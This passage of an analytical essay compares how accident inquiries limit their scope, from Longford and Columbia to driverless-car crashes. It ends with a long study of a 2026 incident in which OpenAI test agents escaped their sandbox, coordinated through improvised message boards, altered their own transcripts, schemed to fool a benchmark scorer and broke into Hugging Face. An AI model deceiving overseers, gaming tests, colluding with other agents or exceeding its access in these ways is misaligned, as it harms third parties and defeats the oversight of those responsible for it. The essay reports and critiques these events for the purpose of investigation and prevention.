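| Victoria's main labour council | Weak regulation | Macro | Prevention |
| The commissioners | No training or procedures for a loss of warm oil | Meso | Legal liability |

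Parties with money or reputation at stake put those interests first. The explosion had cost Victorian industry more than a billion Australian dollars, and insurers who had paid much of this wanted to recover it from Esso. Esso denied that any organisational failure had contributed to the explosion. One of its managers testified that moving the engineers away from the plant was irrelevant, partly because they could still see its data. The commissioners disagreed, saying that phone calls and visits did not replace the informal conversations through which operators had learned from engineers.

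The two parties that Hopkins classes as concerned with prevention emphasised different causes because they had different powers. Counsel assisting, the lawyer who presented the evidence for the Commission, took the viewpoint of a manager and said little about government. The labour council had no control over Esso's managers but could lobby ministers, so it stressed regulation. Both choices fit Rasmussen's third reason for stopping, that a cure is available, but the available cures differed.

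Hopkins had to infer these motives from what the parties stressed, and some choices fit more than one principle. A labour council, for example, might want stricter regulation for its members' sake whether or not a plant had exploded. According to Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis*, Hopkins had been an expert witness at the Commission, so he wasn't a complete outsider. His chart includes poor maintenance priorities, but Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, reports that maintenance did not contribute. The table is strong evidence that parties who heard the same testimony stressed different causes, but weaker evidence of why they did.

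The commissioners did recognise most of the other factors, but they called the lack of training and procedures the "real causes" and the rest "contributing factors". The but-for test can't rank causes this way. The commissioners based the ranking on the law, because their terms of reference asked whether Esso's breaches of legislation had contributed, and the lack of training and procedures was the most direct breach. Despite this ranking, the remedy included a macro-level change. Clarke reports that Victoria passed new legislation for hazardous plants and created a special unit to enforce it.

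### What nobody stressed

No party stressed Exxon's hands-off control of its subsidiaries or the pressure of the market, although both are on Hopkins's chart.

The terms of reference partly explain the silence about Exxon. Clarke summarises them as requiring the Commission to determine what had caused the accident, whether specified factors had contributed, and what Esso and its partner BHP should do to avoid a repeat. Exxon was not a party, and the Commission did not investigate its role. None of the three principles gave anyone else a reason to raise it. The insurers were pursuing Esso, the legal breaches were Esso's, and those interested in prevention were focused on plant managers or ministers in Melbourne.

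The labour council, with support from Esso and the opposition Labor Party, asked the Commission to extend its inquiry, but the request failed. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, accused the state government of setting narrow terms of reference to hide its own part in replacing safety rules with self-regulation. A wide scope can also suit somebody's interests, as it might have suited Esso here by spreading the blame to the government.

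The market went unmentioned because it is part of the normal background of business, and nobody at the Commission could gain anything by blaming it. Hopkins calls it the ultimate cause in an important sense, but the evidence for that is thinner than for the causes below it. Esso had carried out HAZOPs at the two other gas plants on the same site, in the same market. Market pressure may explain why managers were looking for savings, but it doesn't explain why they saved on this study. Hopkins is still right that if such pressure is permanent, regulation has to counteract it.

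Later proceedings did not fill these gaps. In 2001 a court fined Esso A$2 million for eleven breaches of safety law, and the judge held that the events "were the responsibility of Esso; no one else". The coroner then based his findings on the Commission's report, the prosecution's summary and the judgment. Evidence had passed from the coroner's first investigation to the Commission and back again. Three official bodies agreed about Esso, but they had largely used the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the conclusion than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

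### What an analyst's position allows

Dien and colleagues use Longford in a wider argument about the people who analyse accidents. An analyst usually belongs to one of Rasmussen's levels of control. Analysts who work for a plant's management may set aside causes at the company's head office, because only head office could order the remedy. Even analysts who don't fear head office may do this, because they think a useful report is one their own manager can act on.

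Organisations also avoid topics that would hurt their morale and self-image, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Dien and colleagues quote. Engineers may find it hard to think of an organisation as a cause, even when they describe failures of communication in their own work. Staff who suspect an inquiry will be used against them tend to describe the official procedure instead of what they really do.

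Bringing in outsiders solves some of these problems, because they find it easier to ask questions that insiders avoid. But outside inspectors have their own stop rules. Sagan cites research by Hawkins in which safety inspectors tended to report problems based on whether they thought they could win a case, rather than on how dangerous the problems were. Dien and colleagues conclude that no position is perfect, and that organisations should protect analysts who bring bad news.

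### How the Columbia board widened its inquiry

Their main example of an inquiry that went further is the one into the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch, and hot air entered through the damage during re-entry. An inquiry could have stopped at this physical cause, or at the engineers and managers who misjudged the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of its report, criticises investigations that stop at either point, because they usually lead to repairing a part and retraining an employee.

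The Board began in an unpromising position. NASA's own emergency plan created it, and NASA's administrator signed its charter. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the members thought the first version of the charter did not make them independent enough, and they had it rewritten within three weeks. The new terms gave them:

- their own staff, budget and records
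- a chairman who could appoint further members
- the right to publish minority reports
- simultaneous release of the report to NASA, Congress, the White House, the public and the astronauts' families, so that NASA could not screen it first

The administrator also waived the rule that the Board follow NASA's standard procedures for investigating mishaps. The Board later asked him to take the senior managers of *Columbia*'s last flight off the investigation, and he reassigned several people.

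Members of Congress had also pressed for a broader charter. In a letter quoted by Spaceflight Now, they asked the president for a mandate that covered management issues and "pressures on the system". *The Gehman Board*, an account in The Space Review by a former member of the Board's staff, describes the congressional pressure as unnecessary because the chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, already believed that more than a mechanical failure had destroyed the shuttle.

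The Board had 13 members and more than 120 staff, and conducted over 200 formal interviews. It promised witnesses confidentiality, which dealt with the fear of blame that Dien and colleagues describe. One of its four working groups studied NASA's history, budget and culture. The final report gives these factors as much weight as the foam, and traces the shuttle's problems through decades of decisions by NASA, the White House and Congress.

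The Board found organisational causes partly because it had decided early to look for them, so "what you look for is what you find" applies to wide inquiries as well as narrow ones. NASA had also had tight budgets and shifting priorities during many successful flights, which makes it hard to prove that they caused this loss. But in the wider search, investigators also found a problem that anyone could check. NASA was flying bolt catchers, parts of the booster rockets, that had failed certification. These had nothing to do with the foam and could have destroyed another shuttle. *The Space Review* adds that the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* accident had looked at foam strikes and not identified them as a danger.

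Even this inquiry stopped short of judging individual responsibility, which the Board left to NASA and Congress. Witnesses could speak more freely as a result. According to *The Space Review*, Gehman removed some material very late in the editing, and a few staff members wanted to put more blame on NASA's past and current leaders. They worried that Congress would find it harder to act on a vague report.

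The Board was also not fully independent of NASA, since some 400 NASA engineers supported the inquiry. It therefore set up a separate team to decide which of NASA's analyses needed checking and to run its own tests where necessary. Many Board members had known little about the shuttle programme beyond their own specialities, and the history group had to teach them how the budget and policy had developed.

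### Several analyses side by side

Few accidents will get an inquiry on that scale. For major accidents, Dien and colleagues propose that several teams analyse the organisation in parallel, then compare and discuss their results until they agree on one account. They admit that this would take a lot of time and money.

The Longford submissions suggest two conditions for using several investigation teams successfully. First, the teams need different terms of reference as well as different members. All seven parties that offered an explanation at Longford left out Exxon, the parent company, and an eighth party bound by the same terms would probably have done so too. A team with authority to question Exxon would have added more. Second, the teams need to collect some of their evidence separately, or they will repeat one another, as the coroner repeated the Commission.

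The last step of the proposal, which requires four teams to agree on one account, is the most doubtful. The agreed account may leave out a cause that only one team found, and finding such causes is the reason to pay for extra teams. The teams could instead publish a common list that shows who found each cause, who rejected it and why. This would also give the commissioning body less room to choose the account it liked best.

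### A test car in Tempe

Inquiries into driverless cars already divide the work in a similar way. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent federal agency with a mandate to find the probable causes of transport accidents. The investigators established from the car's data that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its designers allowed the brakes to handle, as they had left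 emergencies to the operator. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It then listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also named the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

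Other facts support the same conclusion. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

The prosecutors reached their decision on Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The case had moved to Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest in the county where the crash happened (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and, according to Jones Day (2019), gave no further reasons. The county attorney referred the operator's conduct back to the Tempe police, who had already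 called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The criminal case thus stopped at the micro level, while the safety investigation continued through the company to the state. But the NTSB also put the operator first. In its sentence on probable cause, it cited her looking at her phone. It listed the reasons why one person was sitting alone in that car, watching a system that could not brake for an emergency, as "contributing" factors. Dien and colleagues wrote in 2012 that boards such as the NTSB still concentrated on technical failures and front-line staff. The Tempe investigation plainly went beyond that, but its ranking of causes still reflects that focus.

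### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how its staff had dealt with regulators after the crash, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and told the car to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that staff had failed to point out the dragging, but that the evidence did not establish that they intended to deceive.

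By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger and misleading information from the company. A separate federal order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. Cruise's early reports under it left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal road safety agency $1.5 million. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

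| Inquiry | Who ordered it | Question | Team and evidence | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe: NTSB | Standing mandate from Congress | Probable cause and prevention | Federal investigators; car data, video, company practices | Uber's safety culture and government oversight |
| Tempe: county attorney | Referral from another county | Whether Uber was criminally liable | Prosecutors; evidence not described in the letter | No case against Uber; operator referred to police |
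| Cruise: Quinn Emanuel | Cruise | How staff dealt with regulators | Lawyers; internal messages and interviews | Company leadership |
| Cruise: Exponent | Cruise | Technical cause | Engineers; car data and software | The software's reading of the collision |
| Cruise: California regulator | Its own licensing powers | Whether the cars could stay on the road | Officials; video and Cruise's statements | Suspension of permits |
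| Cruise: federal road safety agency | Its own powers | Whether Cruise had reported the crash fully | Officials; Cruise's crash reports | Penalty and closer supervision |

The company-funded inquiry publicly criticised Cruise's leaders, but it left open the question of intent, which carried the greatest legal risk. The company's later admission went further. This difference doesn't prove that the lawyers favoured their client, because prosecutors have powers that a law firm lacks, and companies sometimes accept a damaging statement to end a case. It does show why a reader should want other sources besides the report the company paid for.

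Splitting the work between lawyers and engineers also left a gap. Exponent could explain the wrong manoeuvre and Quinn Emanuel the poor disclosure, but neither assignment covered the testing and release decisions that led Cruise to put cars on the street before they could recognise a person underneath them.

### Different duties or bias

A prosecutor may decline to charge a company that managed its risks badly, because criminal law requires a defined offence and a high standard of proof, and a poor safety culture may not be an offence at all. The NTSB, by contrast, cannot assign fault under its rules, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A prosecutor and the NTSB could both do their jobs perfectly and still name different causes, as the court and the researchers could in the dialysis deaths.

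This is a good reply to anyone who treats every difference as bias. It partly applies even to Esso's submission, because a company's lawyers are supposed to argue its case. The law also explains part of the difference between Esso's conviction and the decision about Uber. Victoria had a statute requiring employers to provide a safe workplace as far as practicable, so failing to train workers was itself an offence. Legislators who want courts to reach the meso level can write laws that allow it.

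But a duty explains why an inquiry stopped where it did only if somebody states that duty. The Yavapai letter gives no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the prosecutors thought Uber's conduct was not criminal, thought a crime would be too hard to prove, or never looked closely at how Uber supervised its operators. A one-page explanation would have settled this without changing the decision.

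Even when all the investigators are carrying out legitimate duties, they may not cover the whole accident between them. At Longford, every party could defend its own choice, yet nobody examined Exxon's role. A practical way to find such gaps is to compare the questions investigators asked in all the inquiries and look for what is missing. In Tempe, the NTSB's mandate was wide enough to include the company and the state. After the Cruise crash, none of the investigators listed in the table had been asked to explain the company's decision to release the cars.

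The way an inquiry's findings will be used may also affect how frank witnesses are. At Longford, one Commission had to identify both the causes and any breaches of the law, and witnesses were cross-examined by parties with a billion dollars at stake. The *Columbia* board and the NTSB kept learning separate from liability, and both traced causes further into the organisation. Two examples can't show that the separation was the reason, since both bodies also had more independence and a broader question to answer. Separation also has a drawback, because people harmed in an accident may want to use the best account of it in court.

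## Inquiries into failures of language models and AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents had instructions to attack test programs, but nobody had told them to attack another company. As after the Tempe crash, several bodies, including both companies, two outside research organisations and the State of California, examined the same events for different reasons.

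### The break-in and who noticed it

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Some agents got stuck and began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They also used the store to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

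According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face made the break-in public, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's technical report says a separate alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents. The two companies then compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server.

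Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and were trying to get answers to a cybersecurity test. As the victim of the break-in, Hugging Face could examine its own servers but couldn't take the search much further, because OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and knew how it had set up the test. In Rasmussen's terms, the search probably ended because information ran out.

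### What METR could ask

OpenAI also asked two outside organisations to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They were METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

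The agreement with OpenAI set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was sensible to ask, and the test had contributed, but the question also directed attention to a test that other people had designed.

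*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), lists what the agreement left out. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

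OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because agents first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and the last because the attack on Hugging Face ended that day. These dates make sense for an inquiry into that attack, but agents had been using improvised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

OpenAI was only partly responsible for the narrow scope. In July METR had proposed that AI companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the central questions were what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already suggested. METR's proposal would have extended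 the investigation to training, which the agreement did not allow, but it also concentrated on the model rather than the managers.

The agreement kept METR from pursuing one possible cause. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another. METR notes that investigating this was out of scope. OpenAI did investigate it, and concluded that the agents' improvised communication had probably developed from that training. None of Rasmussen's three reasons for stopping quite fits METR's case, because the investigators knew what to look into next but had agreed not to investigate it.

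### Records that the agents had altered

Within those limits, METR had much better access than the outsiders who tried to explain EchoLeak from public information. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' visible reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. METR also questioned nine researchers in some depth. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

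Few accident investigators have had to check whether the system they were investigating had changed its own records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test of the technique, but a more skilful alteration would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because some of the agents' computers had been reset.

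To check how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This check covers the main board between 7 and 13 July. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software store and erased the earlier messages from the live system. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, so a later inquiry might be able to read more.

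Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR found that the model made errors that a human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. The model once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

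GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. METR worried that it described the agents too charitably. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as something harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second instance of the model review the case, and that instance suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that the model was lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

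Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, as readers suggested in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the report's page on the discussion site LessWrong. People would still have needed to check a larger sample by hand.

### Why the agents attacked

The inquiries give different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which is close to Hugging Face's explanation. According to METR, most of the activity on the message board leading up to the attack was devoted to fooling the test's scoring, and the attack grew out of that work.

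Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

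OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, also includes this explanation. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers somewhere safer could stop agents that were only looking for answers, but would have done little to stop agents that already had them and were worried about the marking.

METR's account is better supported. It relies partly on the agents' visible reasoning, which can mislead, but the messages the agents sent one another also support it. But METR says only that learning about the scorer "seemed" to be the main motive, and an AI analyst chose many of the passages the investigators read.

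METR also explained why so many agents were looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be attacked in the way the instructions require. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had also given some agents enough computing time to keep trying for days. METR's explanation therefore covers the design of the test and the shared software store, both at the micro level, but stops before asking who had checked the test for impossible tasks.

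### OpenAI's review of itself

OpenAI could search its training records as well as the transcripts, and its review went further back. Its own staff did most of the work. Its outside lawyers also took part, as did CrowdStrike, a security firm OpenAI had hired to assist the lawyers.

| Part of the explanation | Last cause OpenAI names | Kind of cause | Stop rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' conduct | Training had rewarded cheating, probing of systems and improvised communication | Technical | A familiar problem with an available cure |
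| Failure of the sandbox | Unknown flaws in the software store, and too few independent barriers | Technical | An available cure |
| Missing safeguards | OpenAI had not extended monitoring and other protections to all internal tests | Organisational | An available cure |
| Missed warnings | Staff did not pass on or act on early signs strongly enough | Organisational | Unclear, because OpenAI is still reviewing this |

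The review shows that engineers don't always stop at a technical fault. OpenAI's blog post lists weak handling of early warnings as a contributing cause and says some signs "should have" led to an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have".

OpenAI also tested one of its explanations by measuring how often a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym, with and without the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use. With them, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that a missing safeguard can be a cause, and benchmarks for tracing agents' errors leave out this kind of test. However, OpenAI does not say which model it tested. It had locked away the one that drove the attack, so the figure may not apply to that model.

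Using every customer safeguard would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure the most a model could do. Monitoring, however, can raise an alarm without making the model less capable. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, and that information was not available in July. The report says that monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work, but it does not say who decided this or whether anybody had asked for more monitoring.

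The table lists the weakness in reporting and the technical problem in separate rows, but the weakness may have helped to produce the problem as well as delaying its discovery. The main model was in training in May and June, while agents were already using the software store to exchange messages. An internal team saw some of this in late May. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced improvised communication, and its more serious forms became more common as one of the training runs went on. If the team's observation had led to a fix in May, later training would probably have had fewer chances to reward the behaviour.

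OpenAI's review contains all the facts needed to see this loop, but it discusses training under "alignment" and the missed warning under "incident response", with a separate remedy for each. As with the eight Swedish manuals, the headings make it easier to list contributing factors than to show how they affected one another. A systemic accident model would prompt investigators to look for such a loop.

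OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline. Agents had exchanged messages in May, taken administrator control of the software store in June and overloaded it in July. The consequences of the break-in at Hugging Face may have been an outlier, but much of the conduct behind it had been going on for two months.

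### The states' allegations

Several American states named inadequate safeguards as the cause before OpenAI or METR had published a report. A coalition wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who released the letter, said in a press release that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General announced an investigation into the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Investigators who start from this description have already chosen a cause, although they may be right.

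California announced its investigation in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of ignoring warnings and misleading the public about safety. It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and take away any profits from the alleged violations.

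*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. A problem shared with other labs would explain why OpenAI's agents tried to cheat, but not why OpenAI left them without monitoring.

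METR's findings and the state's allegation can both be true. The agents would probably not have attacked if they had understood how the test was scored, and they might not have succeeded if someone had been monitoring them. The misunderstanding and the lack of monitoring are both but-for causes. METR looked at the agents because its agreement required it to, and the state looked at the company because it can sue a company but not a model.

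California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). METR traced the attack to attempts to cheat on a test, and OpenAI describes such cheating as a long-standing problem that it has studied for years. This supports the state's claim. But expecting an agent to cheat is different from expecting hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company, using flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

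The state's argument is strongest for the period after 5 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents taking the same test had broken into the system meant to limit their access. A court should ask what the staff knew on the day, given the effect of hindsight in the experiment with hospital incidents, but OpenAI had this warning before the attack.

| Inquiry | Who ordered it | Question | People and records | Where it stopped |
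|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | What the intruders did and reached | Its own staff and outside forensic specialists; its own systems | The intruders' apparent purpose |
| METR | OpenAI, by agreement | Seven questions, mainly about the agents' conduct | Three researchers; transcripts, messages and interviews | Agents' stated reasons and the design of the test |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | How it happened and how to prevent a repeat | Staff, lawyers and CrowdStrike; training records and transcripts | Training, missing safeguards and weak escalation |
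| California | The attorney general | Whether OpenAI broke state law | State lawyers; subpoena and OpenAI's publications | Alleged failures by the company; case not decided |

### Records, people and the commissioning body

METR's three visits come close to a natural experiment on how the available records affect an investigation. The team and the agreed questions stayed the same, while OpenAI supplied more material. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents that took part in the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR already had some of these.

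METR says it substantially revised its report after each return visit. For example, it had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project. On the third visit, it learned that this was the name of an agent that had been directing much of the work. The comparison is confounded, because the team also had more time and ten times as much computing capacity by the end. The example still shows that a team can misread the structure of an event when someone else has selected the evidence.

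The effect of the investigators' expertise is harder to judge. METR's team came from organisations that study AI, and nobody on it was there to examine how a company makes decisions. Adding a specialist in organisations would have changed little, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI's reviewers included security and alignment staff, and the two longest sets of lessons in the technical report concern those subjects. This fits the idea that investigators find what they know how to look for, but both subjects were plainly important here, so any competent team would have covered them.

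The commissioning body's influence is the easiest to see. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private version had more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR could say whether it thought anything important was missing, and it said nothing was, except where marked in the text.

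METR knew that a report a company disliked might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The Swedish investigators who anticipated objections to their proposals worked under similar pressure, although investigators rarely admit this in accident reports.

Some readers on LessWrong objected to calling the inquiry independent. One wanted a neutral body with control over its own report and the kind of access the NTSB has. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their evidence proved incomplete. Both points are fair, since OpenAI gave METR considerable help in answering the agreed questions, but METR could not compel it to answer others.

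California did have such power. According to Xinhua, the state's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the two totals may use different definitions of an incident. If they are right, the subpoena produced information that METR's six-day cooperative inquiry was not meant to find, since its agreement did not let it examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern.

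### The reasons for the limits

OpenAI had defensible reasons for some of these limits. Details of how it trained an unreleased model are trade secrets. Its own inquiry was still under way when METR arrived, and OpenAI said that recovering the exact time of every action would have taken too much time and computing power. Both reports withheld the names of some outside services that the agents had used, which protects organisations that did not choose to be involved.

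Security was the reason that limited the investigation most. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said its own researchers could no longer use it either. This was a cautious response to a model that had just helped to break into another company. But METR could not then rerun the model under different conditions, for example after telling it that nobody would check how it got the answer. METR had to infer the effect of that mistaken belief from the transcripts. A supervised trial on computers with no outside connection might have tested this effect at an acceptable risk.

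Litigation probably mattered too. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, and companies often use this arrangement to keep parts of an investigation confidential. The caution was understandable, since California cites the company's own later reports about agents disabling monitoring and becoming harder to supervise in its complaint. A company that sees its published findings used against it may publish less next time. But the state also argues that OpenAI disclosed too little in the first place, and the public could not check this if only voluntary reports existed.

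None of these reasons fully explains why METR could not assess how staff had handled the warnings. Such an assessment need not reveal how to train a model. Lack of time is a better explanation, since OpenAI first planned for the inquiry to last two days, but it would justify postponing the question rather than excluding it.

### The decision to restart the tests

No published inquiry explains the decisions that OpenAI's managers and staff made before the break-in. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed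 the tests on 7 July, but agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The report does not say who received their findings, why they did not reach the leaders or who approved the restart. The technical report's timeline of key events lists what agents did almost to the minute on some days, but leaves out the sighting in late May and the advice of 27 June.

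*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review on LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The blog post does quote the models at length. Omitting the employees' reasoning is more serious, because without it nobody outside the company can explain why the test kept running.

The on-call staff may have given the advice of 27 June because they thought strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test. They may also have doubted their authority to stop somebody else's experiment, or known that a release depended on the results. OpenAI's new rules on who can stop a run would help if the staff doubted their authority, but much less if they thought the behaviour was normal or if everyone knew that stopping would delay a release.

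OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may yet answer these questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its review stopped there because the facts were unclear, because a cure was already available or because the answer would have been embarrassing or legally risky. California's lawsuit could make the relevant messages and testimony public, but much of that evidence may never come out if the two sides settle first.
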